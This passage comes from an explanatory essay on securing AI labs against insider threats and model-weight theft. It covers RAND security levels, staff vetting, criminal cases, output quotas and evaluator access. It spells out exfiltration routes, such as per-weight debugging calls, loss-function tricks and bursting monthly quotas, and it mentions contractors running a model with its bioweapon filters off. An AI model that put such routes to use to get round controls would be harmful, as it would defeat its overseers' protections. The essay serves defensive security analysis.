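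4. The software checks the chosen passages against the current permissions on the original files, because the stored list may be a day old.
5. Only then does the text reach the model. The software also keeps stored answers separate, so that one person's answer doesn't go to a colleague with fewer rights.

Telling the model in its system prompt not to reveal confidential files does not replace checking each employee's access, because it already has the text and a persistent user may get the model to repeat it.

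This procedure has a weakness. Suppose that in 2023 a manager at the 300-person company plans to close a branch office and saves a list of 22 jobs to cut. A director can't open the folder before a meeting, so the manager shares it with "everyone in the company" and forgets to remove the access. Management drops the plan. Nobody comes across the folder for three years because nobody has a reason to look there.

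In 2026 the company switches on an assistant. A sales representative at the branch asks it what the company plans for the office. The search checks the representative's permissions, finds that everyone may open the folder, and passes the list of 22 names to the model. Although every check worked correctly, the representative now believes that 22 colleagues are about to lose their jobs.

Checks at retrieval can enforce only the permissions that exist. Before switching the assistant on, the company should search for files shared with everyone, starting with personnel, pay and legal matters, and ask the owners whether they meant to share them. If it finds the folder only afterwards, it has to correct the sharing, refresh the index, delete stored answers that drew on the folder and read the log to see who received them. An attribute rule adds a second barrier. If the company labels the folder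 "personnel" and lets only the personnel team and named directors open anything with that label, other employees can't open the folder even if someone shared it with everyone by mistake.

### Tools that nobody approved

Employees also share company data with AI tools that their employer has never examined. For example, someone might paste a contract into a personal chatbot account for a summary, or invite a free transcription service to a client meeting. Microsoft includes discovering such tools among its 19 duties. These employees usually want to finish a task faster, so they are insiders only in the broad sense that includes people who make harmful mistakes.

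The company loses every control described above. It has no log of the conversation, no contract with the supplier about keeping the text or training on it, and no way to close the account when the employee leaves. Tools that connect to company systems are more dangerous than pasting. An employee who clicks "allow" so that an outside assistant can sort their email may give its supplier continuing access to the whole mailbox, and a thief who breaks into that supplier would get the mailbox too.

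The company usually responds by checking network records to see which AI services staff use, requiring an administrator's approval before an outside application can connect to company accounts, and blocking uploads of files with sensitive labels. It also needs to offer an approved tool that does the job, because staff who are only given a ban can use their own phones, where the company can't see what they do. These measures would not stop a determined thief, who can photograph a screen, but they greatly reduce the number of honest staff who leak data by accident. Those staff are probably the larger problem for a company of 300.

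### Grading staff at the strongest laboratories

Some security specialists want laboratories that expect attention from foreign intelligence services to grade their staff much as governments do. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, works with security staff from the laboratories to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assigns every position in a laboratory one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which grade the protection around a system. The laboratory reviews each position's level every year and whenever the job changes significantly.

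| Staff level | Checks | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, baseline company access | Background disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Background disclosure form; closer monitoring than SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
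| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their referees | Notice of travel; acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Interviews; rescreening every 13 months; intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after they leave |

Each level keeps the obligations of the levels below it, so a custodian also reports travel and foreign contacts. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Contractors who develop components also receive levels.

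The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government gives to applicants for security clearances. Staff at all five levels complete it, including those who never go near a model. Rescreening intervals also differ little between levels. Over ten years, a junior employee would go through about seven rescreenings and a weight custodian about nine. The top level differs from the bottom mainly in interviews, monitoring and the rules about pairs.

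RAND similarly makes insider threat programmes one of its main recommendations to laboratories. Under NIST's catalogue of controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, one senior official is responsible for such a programme. A team drawn from several departments combines computer logs with other information, including personnel records, because some insider crimes follow months of visible trouble at work. The programme also trains staff in what to notice, and the organisation assesses its own performance. Thiergart and colleagues add that the team should be able to suspend a person's access when warning signs appear.

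Personnel measures matter more for some assets than others. A laboratory can cap the number of people with access to a model's weights, but RAND points out that far more people need to know its architecture, and that an engineer can leave with it memorized. Revoking access doesn't erase what someone has learned, so a laboratory has to be careful about who learns such information.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also proposes clearance-like systems for laboratories outside classified government work, with dedicated officers to run them. It recommends that laboratories apply "need-to-know" rigorously, which it explains as matching people's clearance to the sensitivity of what they see. This explanation is incomplete, because governments usually treat need-to-know as a separate test. Clearance establishes that a person can be trusted with material of a certain grade, but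 their job must also require the particular document. An engineer with the highest clearance would therefore be refused documents from a project they don't work on.

### What insiders could reach

A company that skips the need-to-know test ends up trusting every employee with everything. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article that NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, that some OpenAI staff had complained of this since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said the company kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Staff kept much of the research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but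 an AI agent can now search it.

OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work, that it keeps much of the most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Even so, the shared repository makes every employee's account valuable to outsiders. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. If OpenAI had limited each account to its owner's projects, the same break-in would probably have exposed much less.

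Two criminal cases bear on the argument about insiders. The recent one is still before the courts, so the details below are allegations. *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* (ANI) gives the Justice Department's account. OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators think someone installed it two days earlier. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined in July 2025, of installing it. They say that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, and that on 5 October he went in and looked behind the television. Security staff then found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere. Agents arrested him on 9 October, or on 8 October according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*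 (The National, 2026).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets, and OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. A judge first refused bail, then released him in late November on a $1 million bond. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the complaint does not establish any role for the Saudi government.

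If the allegations are true, several per-employee controls failed or came too late. Alfozan entered the room without authorisation. According to a court filing that Reuters cites, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A product engineer has no obvious need for such documents, and with narrower permissions the tool should not have found them. Investigators could trace his internal searches for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, but the case began with a physical discovery in the room.

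Prosecutors later told the court that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline states the charge as fact, reports that he also kept AI-generated transcripts and uploaded some recordings to the file-storage service Dropbox. His lawyer denies any covert ties to the Saudi government. The recorder behind the television was in place for only about two days that month, so many of the recordings must have come from somewhere else, possibly meetings he attended. Access rules can do little to stop an invited colleague from recording a meeting on a phone.

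Regular rescreening might not have helped either. Under the SL5 draft's timetable, someone hired in July 2025 would be rescreened in August 2026 at the highest level, a month before the alleged recordings, or in January 2027 at the lowest level, the month of the trial. The rescreening would also depend heavily on what he chose to disclose.

The other case has reached a verdict. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The indictment put the number at over 1,000. Meanwhile he was discussing a senior post at a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* summarises the prosecutors' claims that he told Google about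 neither company and had an intern use his identity card while he was in China to make him seem to be at work.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day. He is appealing, and the State Department has since placed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

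Ding's case supports the view more strongly than Alfozan's. The copying went on for almost a year, and a rule against sending confidential files to personal storage accounts, if Google had enforced it, would have targeted exactly this. The borrowed card also supports checking facts against each other. An attribute system can catch a card opening a door in California while its owner is in China, if somebody connects the door records to the travel records. Background checks would have done little, since Google hired him three years before the copying started.

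Ding took hardware and software designs, and prosecutors say Alfozan recorded conversations, so both cases concern knowledge that many employees need, not model weights. The US Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces another indictment, of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other firms and moving some to Iran, though the charges are not a finding of guilt. Outside AI, AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that a jury in 2022 found a former Twitter worker guilty of spying for Saudi officials. Foreign governments do recruit inside technology companies, but four cases can't show how often, and court cases include only the insiders who got caught.

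### The costs to staff, and to the work

Critics of this view mostly accept the case for narrower permissions. They object to the vetting and monitoring that come with it.

The most obvious objection is privacy. Under the SL5 draft, even a receptionist would fill in a form modelled on one used for government secrets. NIST warns that using personnel records to look for insider threats could raise significant privacy concerns, and it wants lawyers involved. Employment law also sets limits, which vary by country. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the engineer knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

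Proponents reply that a company can log which files a person opened without recording every word they typed, tell staff what it records, delete old logs, and require two people to agree before anyone reads a named employee's history. These answers are good for an ordinary company but weaker at SL5, the highest security level, where intensive monitoring is the purpose and employees' only real protection is that few people hold such jobs.

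The concern about discrimination by nationality is harder to answer, because the publicised defendants include a Saudi and a Chinese national, and a laboratory may conclude that it should stop hiring foreigners for sensitive work. American law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and generally forbids them to reserve jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Excluding foreigners would also work badly. Suppose a laboratory employs 800 foreign nationals and two of them are thieves. Excluding all 800 would remove 798 honest colleagues and do nothing about dishonest citizens. Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty over time. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010 and was a permanent resident. Alfozan had lived in California since 2015 and had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for 6 November.

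A fairer system asks everyone in a given job the same questions, and the SL5 draft does assign its levels by position. But a duty to report foreign contacts burdens an employee whose parents live in Shanghai much more than one whose parents live in Ohio. A laboratory can reduce this unfairness by treating reported contacts as routine and being suspicious only of concealed ones.

Monitoring can also frighten employees who have important concerns to raise. NIST's warning signs of an insider include "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers", which can also describe an employee who keeps telling managers that a system is unsafe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that the company fired him after he raised security concerns with its board, which OpenAI denies (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

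Some of the best evidence for tighter control at OpenAI came from employees speaking anonymously to reporters. In a New York Times story that DT Next published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two employees said they had warned executives that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. They said the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. OpenAI says that it has internal channels for such concerns and takes them seriously. Thorough monitoring of employees would make sources like these easier to identify, so the public would learn less about the lapses that the monitoring is meant to fix. Proponents can propose a reporting channel that the security team doesn't control and a written ban on using access logs to trace people who use it, but staff would have no way of checking that the company follows the ban.

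Laboratories seem to object to access limits mainly because they slow work down. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". Open discussion also helps laboratories recruit, and a researcher who can read a neighbouring team's code may solve its problem or avoid repeating its mistake. Every restriction reduces these benefits, but less so if a researcher can see that a project exists, ask for access and get an answer within the hour, and if the strict rules cover only the few projects that would matter to a rival. Adding controls late can also slow a laboratory down. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the people Reuters spoke to, and building the controls earlier might have disrupted the company less.

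Private vetting may not be good enough to stop the attackers that laboratories fear. A company can check criminal records and call references, but it can't consult intelligence files, and US law bars most private employers from giving staff lie-detector tests. An agent prepared by a capable state would have clean records and good references. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting "is inherently limited" and leave open whether it can suffice at SL5. They suggest classified contracts, information-sharing with government or new legal powers, and *AI Security Priorities* proposes that the government's AI Security Center give companies intelligence about insider threats. Any of these measures would involve the state in decisions about who may work on AI, which some staff would regard as worse than the original problem.

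In the meantime, the SL5 draft compensates with dual authorisation for operations on protected models. Even if a laboratory cannot tell which of its engineers are dishonest, a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice to steal a model.

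## The case for a separate, stricter regime for model weights

Requiring a second person's approval forces a dishonest engineer to find an accomplice, but it also slows down honest engineers, so a laboratory can't require it for every task. Some security specialists would reserve it, along with much stricter rules, for model weights. They accept ordinary administrator roles for most of an AI system, but think those roles grant too much access when the asset is a file that anyone who steals it can run.

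Nobody can undo a theft of model weights. A company can restore a deleted database, cancel a stolen key or rewrite a system prompt, but it can't recall a copied file. The weights are also easy to carry, since a 1-terabyte model that may have cost over $100 million to train fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Few people need to read the weights themselves, as RAND points out. A customer needs the model's answers, and a researcher usually needs to run the model or train it further. In both cases, only the software has to read the weights. Ordinary roles tend not to separate using a model from reading its weights, so an account with permission to run a model on a server can usually also read the weight file, and therefore copy it.

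RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers LLaMA, a model still under development, and the complete model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Once copies were on other people's computers, Meta's access rules could no longer protect the model.

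### From a few roles to no direct access

RAND describes an example system for each of its five security levels. The first three rely mostly on permissions, software and monitoring, while the top two, SL4 and SL5, depend much more on hardware and buildings.

At SL1, a laboratory treats weights much like any other confidential file. It gives staff access through a few predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT, encrypts the weights, and logs which account opened them and when. Staff can log in with a password and a code sent by text message, and the laboratory trusts them to keep sensitive files on company machines. RAND considers this insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. For example, an engineer may keep a copy of the weights on a laptop, so an attacker who takes over the laptop gets the model.

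SL2 requires weights to stay on servers and forbids anyone from copying them into an ordinary file on an ordinary disk. Staff log in from the internal network with a hardware security key. They must use the key again for every action, or at least for any action more than about a minute after the last login, so a thief who hijacks an open session has very little time to use it. The system records every action in a log that nobody can edit.

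The laboratory also searches its network for stray copies of the weights, because researchers may have moved some to other servers to work on them. RAND treats gathering all copies into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. A strict limit on one server does not protect the weights if a forgotten server holds the same file.

SL2 lets the whole development team interact with the weights. If that team has 200 members, a thief can target any of 200 accounts. SL3 allows people to read the weights directly only inside a sealed room. Everyone else works through software that makes copying hard. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Nobody would keep such access permanently, and no outside service would get it.

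Under RAND's approval rules, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass them, for instance with an emergency command that forces a change through. Copying the full weights, for instance to equip a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies. The code rule matters as much as the copying rule, because an engineer who could change the serving software alone could make it send out a few weights with each answer and would never need to ask for a copy. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they run, which RAND admits may cause significant delay.

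Under SL3, the machines that hold the weights also can't be shared with other organisations, which rules out the usual arrangement with a cloud provider. Guards look for intruders about every hour, and staff search for hidden devices about every month. Each of two layers of defence must hold even if the other fails completely, and if either layer fails a test, the laboratory must treat the whole system as having failed. RAND also suggests leaving fake weights on a badly protected server, so that anyone who opens them sets off an alarm, although many experts believe such traps don't work.

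An ordinary company can't do all this. RAND wants an SL3 security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of all staff if that is more. The company of 300 in the earlier example has one security engineer and would need 24, or 8 per cent of its workforce. RAND thinks large, trusted security platforms serve small and medium-sized organisations better than their own systems would. A firm that has fine-tuned a public model on its own records can reasonably adopt SL2's rules on servers, hardware keys and stray copies and leave SL3 to the laboratories, as long as it limits and monitors its employees by the means already described.

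### Three ways to use weights that nobody can read

Under SL3, all work on the weights has to go through checked functions, a limited output channel or an isolated room. RAND allows security teams to add other options or reject any of these three they think too weak.

Checked functions are programs that the security team has examined for ways to extract the weights. The function for the public takes in text and returns the model's answer. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggests a pair of functions that let them direct the training without seeing the weights. The first takes in text already converted to numbers and returns the results from the model's last layer. The researcher works out how those results should change, and the second function passes that correction back through the model.

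Examining these functions is harder than it sounds. Suppose the only rule is that no program may output the weights file. An engineer writes a debugging function that returns one weight when given its position, and a reviewer approves it because one number out of 500 billion reveals nothing. The engineer then calls the function for every position and, at a million calls a second, extracts the whole model in under six days.

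RAND adds a less obvious example, a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the result. A loss function is the formula that scores a model during training, and it often includes the weights, to discourage very large values. A thief could write one whose score is the value of a single chosen weight. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a malicious user could learn from billions of calls to a function.

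Even well-designed functions leak some information. Hurel and colleagues cite research that recovered part of a commercial language model through its public interface. An outsider can also train a new model on many of the original's answers, which is known as distillation. OpenAI stated in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models, using automated questions sent through the normal customer interface. Locking up the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so SL3 also limits how fast one account can query the model and uses software to look for suspicious patterns across accounts.

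A limited output channel removes the need to understand the researcher's code. The server accepts any program and data through one connection and returns results through another, at a rate of, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. A loop that reads every weight would still run, but its results could leave only at that rate. The limit is still about nine times the most a person can read, which RAND puts at about 100 bits a second, or 45 kilobytes an hour.

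In the isolated room, engineers can use the weights freely on computers with no outside connections. Guards search people at the door so that nobody carries a storage device in or out. The arrangement relies on how little a person can take away by memory or on paper. Writing down 500 billion weights at one per second would take almost 16,000 years. The search is the weak point, and RAND expects digital devices to become harder to keep out. The room also costs more than the other two methods and is harder to provide for large numbers of people.

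### How long an output quota would hold

RAND also sketches a monthly allowance for the limited channel. Each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, and only a fixed number of accounts, for example 50, would have an allowance. RAND concludes that theft would take long enough to become less feasible or less useful, but it doesn't calculate how long.

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills 1 terabyte. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so a thief has to remove only 250 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte a month, one account would need 250 months, or almost 21 years. Fifty accounts, each taking 1 gigabyte a month, would need five months.

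RAND advises laboratories to allow a further wide margin. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for any given input, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Thieves may also find new ways to shrink the weights. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the space they take up in memory, and preferably less. For the 1-terabyte model, that means 100 gigabytes or less.

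| What the thief takes | Size | One account | Five accounts | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 83 years | 17 years | 20 months |
| Every weight, at 4 bits | 250 GB | 21 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| A tenth of the size in memory | 100 GB | 8 years | 20 months | 2 months |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits | 62.5 GB | 5 years | 13 months | 5 to 6 weeks |

The quota works well against a single thief, whose copy of the model would be several years out of date by the time it was complete. Five colluding employees would all have to use their full allowance every month for over a year without anyone noticing. Fifty employees are unlikely to collude, but an intruder who took over the program that enforces the allowances could use all 50 at once.

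That intruder could also take the 100 gigabytes in two days rather than two months, because a monthly allowance doesn't limit the pace within the month. The 50 accounts could send out 50 gigabytes on 31 January and the rest on 1 February. A monthly quota therefore needs an hourly limit as well. If each account could send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, the same 50 accounts would need about seven months.

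RAND's example figures fit together poorly, either. It suggests keeping total output each year below 1 per cent of the size of the weights, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. A single account with the monthly allowance could take 12 gigabytes a year, and 50 accounts could take 600. To stay under 1 per cent, the 50 researchers could each take only about 17 megabytes a month. RAND offers these figures as illustrations, but a laboratory that copied the allowance and skipped the 1 per cent rule would get far less protection than it expected. It would be safer to fix the yearly total first and divide it among the researchers.

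Limiting output also depends on the model being large. RAND's assumption gives a 20-gigabyte model a useful size of 2 gigabytes, which one account could remove in two months. RAND warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It already suits many ordinary firms poorly, since a bank's fraud-detection model could easily be smaller than one month's allowance.

### What laboratories promise and what the law requires

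Laboratories have published frameworks for managing the worst risks from their models, and these often cover theft. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability, for example in the biology needed for weapons.

Anthropic's public history of the policy includes a list of security plans from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to replace standing high-level access to weights with temporary access that carried the fewest possible permissions. Each request would need a hardware key, a written justification and approval by another employee. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights, and the company would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. These plans come close to SL3. Anthropic described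 them as non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which.

The plans were for the company's third "AI Safety Level", or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic put the standard into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's scope. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

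ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse, but the change makes them differ on protection against insiders, which is what most clearly separates SL3 from SL2. Anthropic's list includes measures that would hinder a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model, but the company doesn't promise that they would stop one. That may be honest, since such a person is very hard to stop, but a customer or regulator who took ASL-3 to mean SL3 would be mistaken.

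Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports under it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix of notes on the safety levels. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security in line with SL2 on RAND's scale for a model that could seriously help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

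Outside graders have given such frameworks low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, mostly borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Much better frameworks were possible, since a company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

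These scores cover risk management as a whole and are weak evidence of how well any company protects its weights. They measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what the companies do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. The findings on wording are more useful here. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. An outsider can't check whether a company has kept a promise to protect weights "as appropriate".

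The law gives these documents some force. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also obliges it to supply its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code's measures for unreleased weights resemble SL3: a register of every device that holds them, strong encryption, limits on output, and a cap on how many people have unrestricted access. Companies can choose other measures that achieve the same goal.

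California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by outsiders or their own staff. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and says it covers the protection of weights. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

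SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company takes on more legal risk by promising more. The law's reporting requirement is also narrow, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory could lose its best model to a foreign competitor without having to report the theft under SB 53.

### Research methods cannot go in the same vault

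A strict regime is possible for model weights because they sit in one file that few people need to read. Neither is true of research methods. In a report RAND published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as an internal document and in its developers' heads. A thief could steal the code, take the document or get a developer to talk, so a laboratory would have to block all three to protect the recipe.

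An output limit doesn't protect a secret that someone can reveal in a phone call. The experts who advised the study saw no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to carry away. Under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the weights would take years to copy out, but a page of notes, at about 3 kilobytes, would take less than half a minute.

Most of the 44 attack vectors in the study also apply to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six because people can see methods and talk about them: outside surveillance, inside surveillance, looking over somebody's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation, approaching former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The 20 experts they consulted in 2025 consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category, which includes bribery, planted job candidates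 and casual talk at conferences.

Because a laboratory can't gather its methods in one place, the study recommends dividing them so that each person knows only part. Each of its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) builds on the matching level of protection for weights.

| Level | How the laboratory divides its research | Some of the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
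| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted disks; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, lists of members and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices or removable storage; controls on screenshots and on copying and pasting |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, so that a privileged user in one can't read another | No AI coding assistants that run on outside machines; strict rules on travel; soundproof rooms |
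| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two of the top compartments | No remote work on protected methods; living quarters on site |

The first two levels are close to what a well-run technology company does anyway, and the experts largely agreed on them. They disagreed about the measures that reduce productivity most. Neither side denied the threat or the lost productivity, so the argument was about whether protecting a particular method is worth that loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a laboratory should protect, and accept that publishing some of them may do more good than harm.

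Their framework makes ISL5 look almost unworkable for AI research. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and they can't do that if nobody may belong to two top compartments. A laboratory could apply this rule to one or two methods at most. Guarding the weights remains the better first investment. It disrupts daily work less, and it also protects some of the methods, because a thief with the weights can work out part of how the laboratory made them.

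### Work that needs to see inside the model

The main objection to SL3 is that it would hinder people who have good reasons to look at the weights. RAND concedes that many existing ways of working fit none of its three interfaces because they give full access. Its examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. A laboratory that adopted SL3 now would break some of these tools and delay the people who use them, including some who are looking for signs that the model is dangerous.

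The quota could seriously hinder interpretability researchers, who often work with activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. One token then yields 2 megabytes of activations, so a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte covers 500 tokens, which is less than a page of text and too little for their research.

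Researchers can stay within a limit on outgoing data by running their analysis on the protected server. A program uploaded there can study billions of activations and return only a chart. At 100 kilobytes a chart, an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month covers 10,000 charts. A debugger can also run on the server and send back only what appears on the screen. At 2 kilobytes a screen, a channel of 400 kilobytes an hour allows 200 screens, more than anyone could read. RAND notes that laboratories may have to develop software for this, partly to stop researchers from using up a month's allowance by accident. Anthropic's plan for tools without direct access to weights takes a similar approach.

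Researchers can also do much of their work on smaller models without these restrictions, although some faults and abilities appear only in full-size models. Other work can be done in the isolated room, but RAND would admit only 50 people to it. Engineers trying to fix a failing training run would compete for those places with researchers checking the model for deception, and the engineers would probably get them unless management reserved places for safety work. The objection applies most strongly to a laboratory that imposes the limits before it has built the tools.

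Outside evaluators are a harder case, because they don't work for the laboratory and it has less control over their computers. Companies and governments increasingly ask them to test whether a model could help with cyber-attacks or weapons, or whether it deceives its users. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops on how to give them access safely and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They describe three levels:

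- Black-box access lets the evaluator ask questions and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds partial information, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and sometimes the ability to train it further.
- White-box access opens everything, including the weights and training data.

Black-box testing is limited because an evaluator can try only some of the possible questions, the choice of questions biases the results, and the answers may suggest the wrong cause for a behaviour. The EU's code of practice therefore commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on what counts as sufficient. A signatory has to guard its weights closely and also open its models to outside evaluators, and it has to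 decide for itself where one duty limits the other.

The two duties conflict less than they seem to. RAND's checked functions can return word probabilities and support further training, which covers most grey-box access. White-box tests could run through a limited output channel or in an isolated room. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar arrangements, including environments that don't allow exports and protected hardware for any work on weights. They also recommend screened staff, logged sessions and credentials that expire automatically. Under such rules, Meta's approved researchers could have studied LLaMA without holding a copy.

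Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high theft risk, but they consider write access the riskiest kind overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They present their ratings as indicative, and stress that stolen credentials and access kept longer than needed add to the danger at every level, including black-box access, which looks harmless.

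A recent incident supports that warning. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. For about two of the several weeks the route was open, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, but someone who wanted only the model's answers would not have needed them.

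Secure access can still compromise evaluators' independence. If they work on the laboratory's machines, its security staff can inspect their programs, watch their sessions and check what they take out. A laboratory that wanted a good result could learn which tests were coming and prepare the model for them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model in their own facility, but the laboratory would then have to send the weights outside, and SL3 prohibits third-party services from accessing them. A contract could bar the laboratory's model developers from seeing the security team's records of an evaluation, but evaluators would have to trust the laboratory to comply.

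## The case for relying on hardware and buildings against state attackers

Most of the SL3 rules for model weights depend on software that somebody administers. A researcher's limit of 1 gigabyte a month holds only while the program that counts the gigabytes works properly, and whoever controls that program can raise the limit. Proponents of the fourth view expect a state to gain that control eventually, by stealing an administrator's account or recruiting the administrator. They conclude that the final limit on outgoing data must be one that no account can lift, such as a cable too slow to carry the model or a chip with no command for exporting the contents of its memory.

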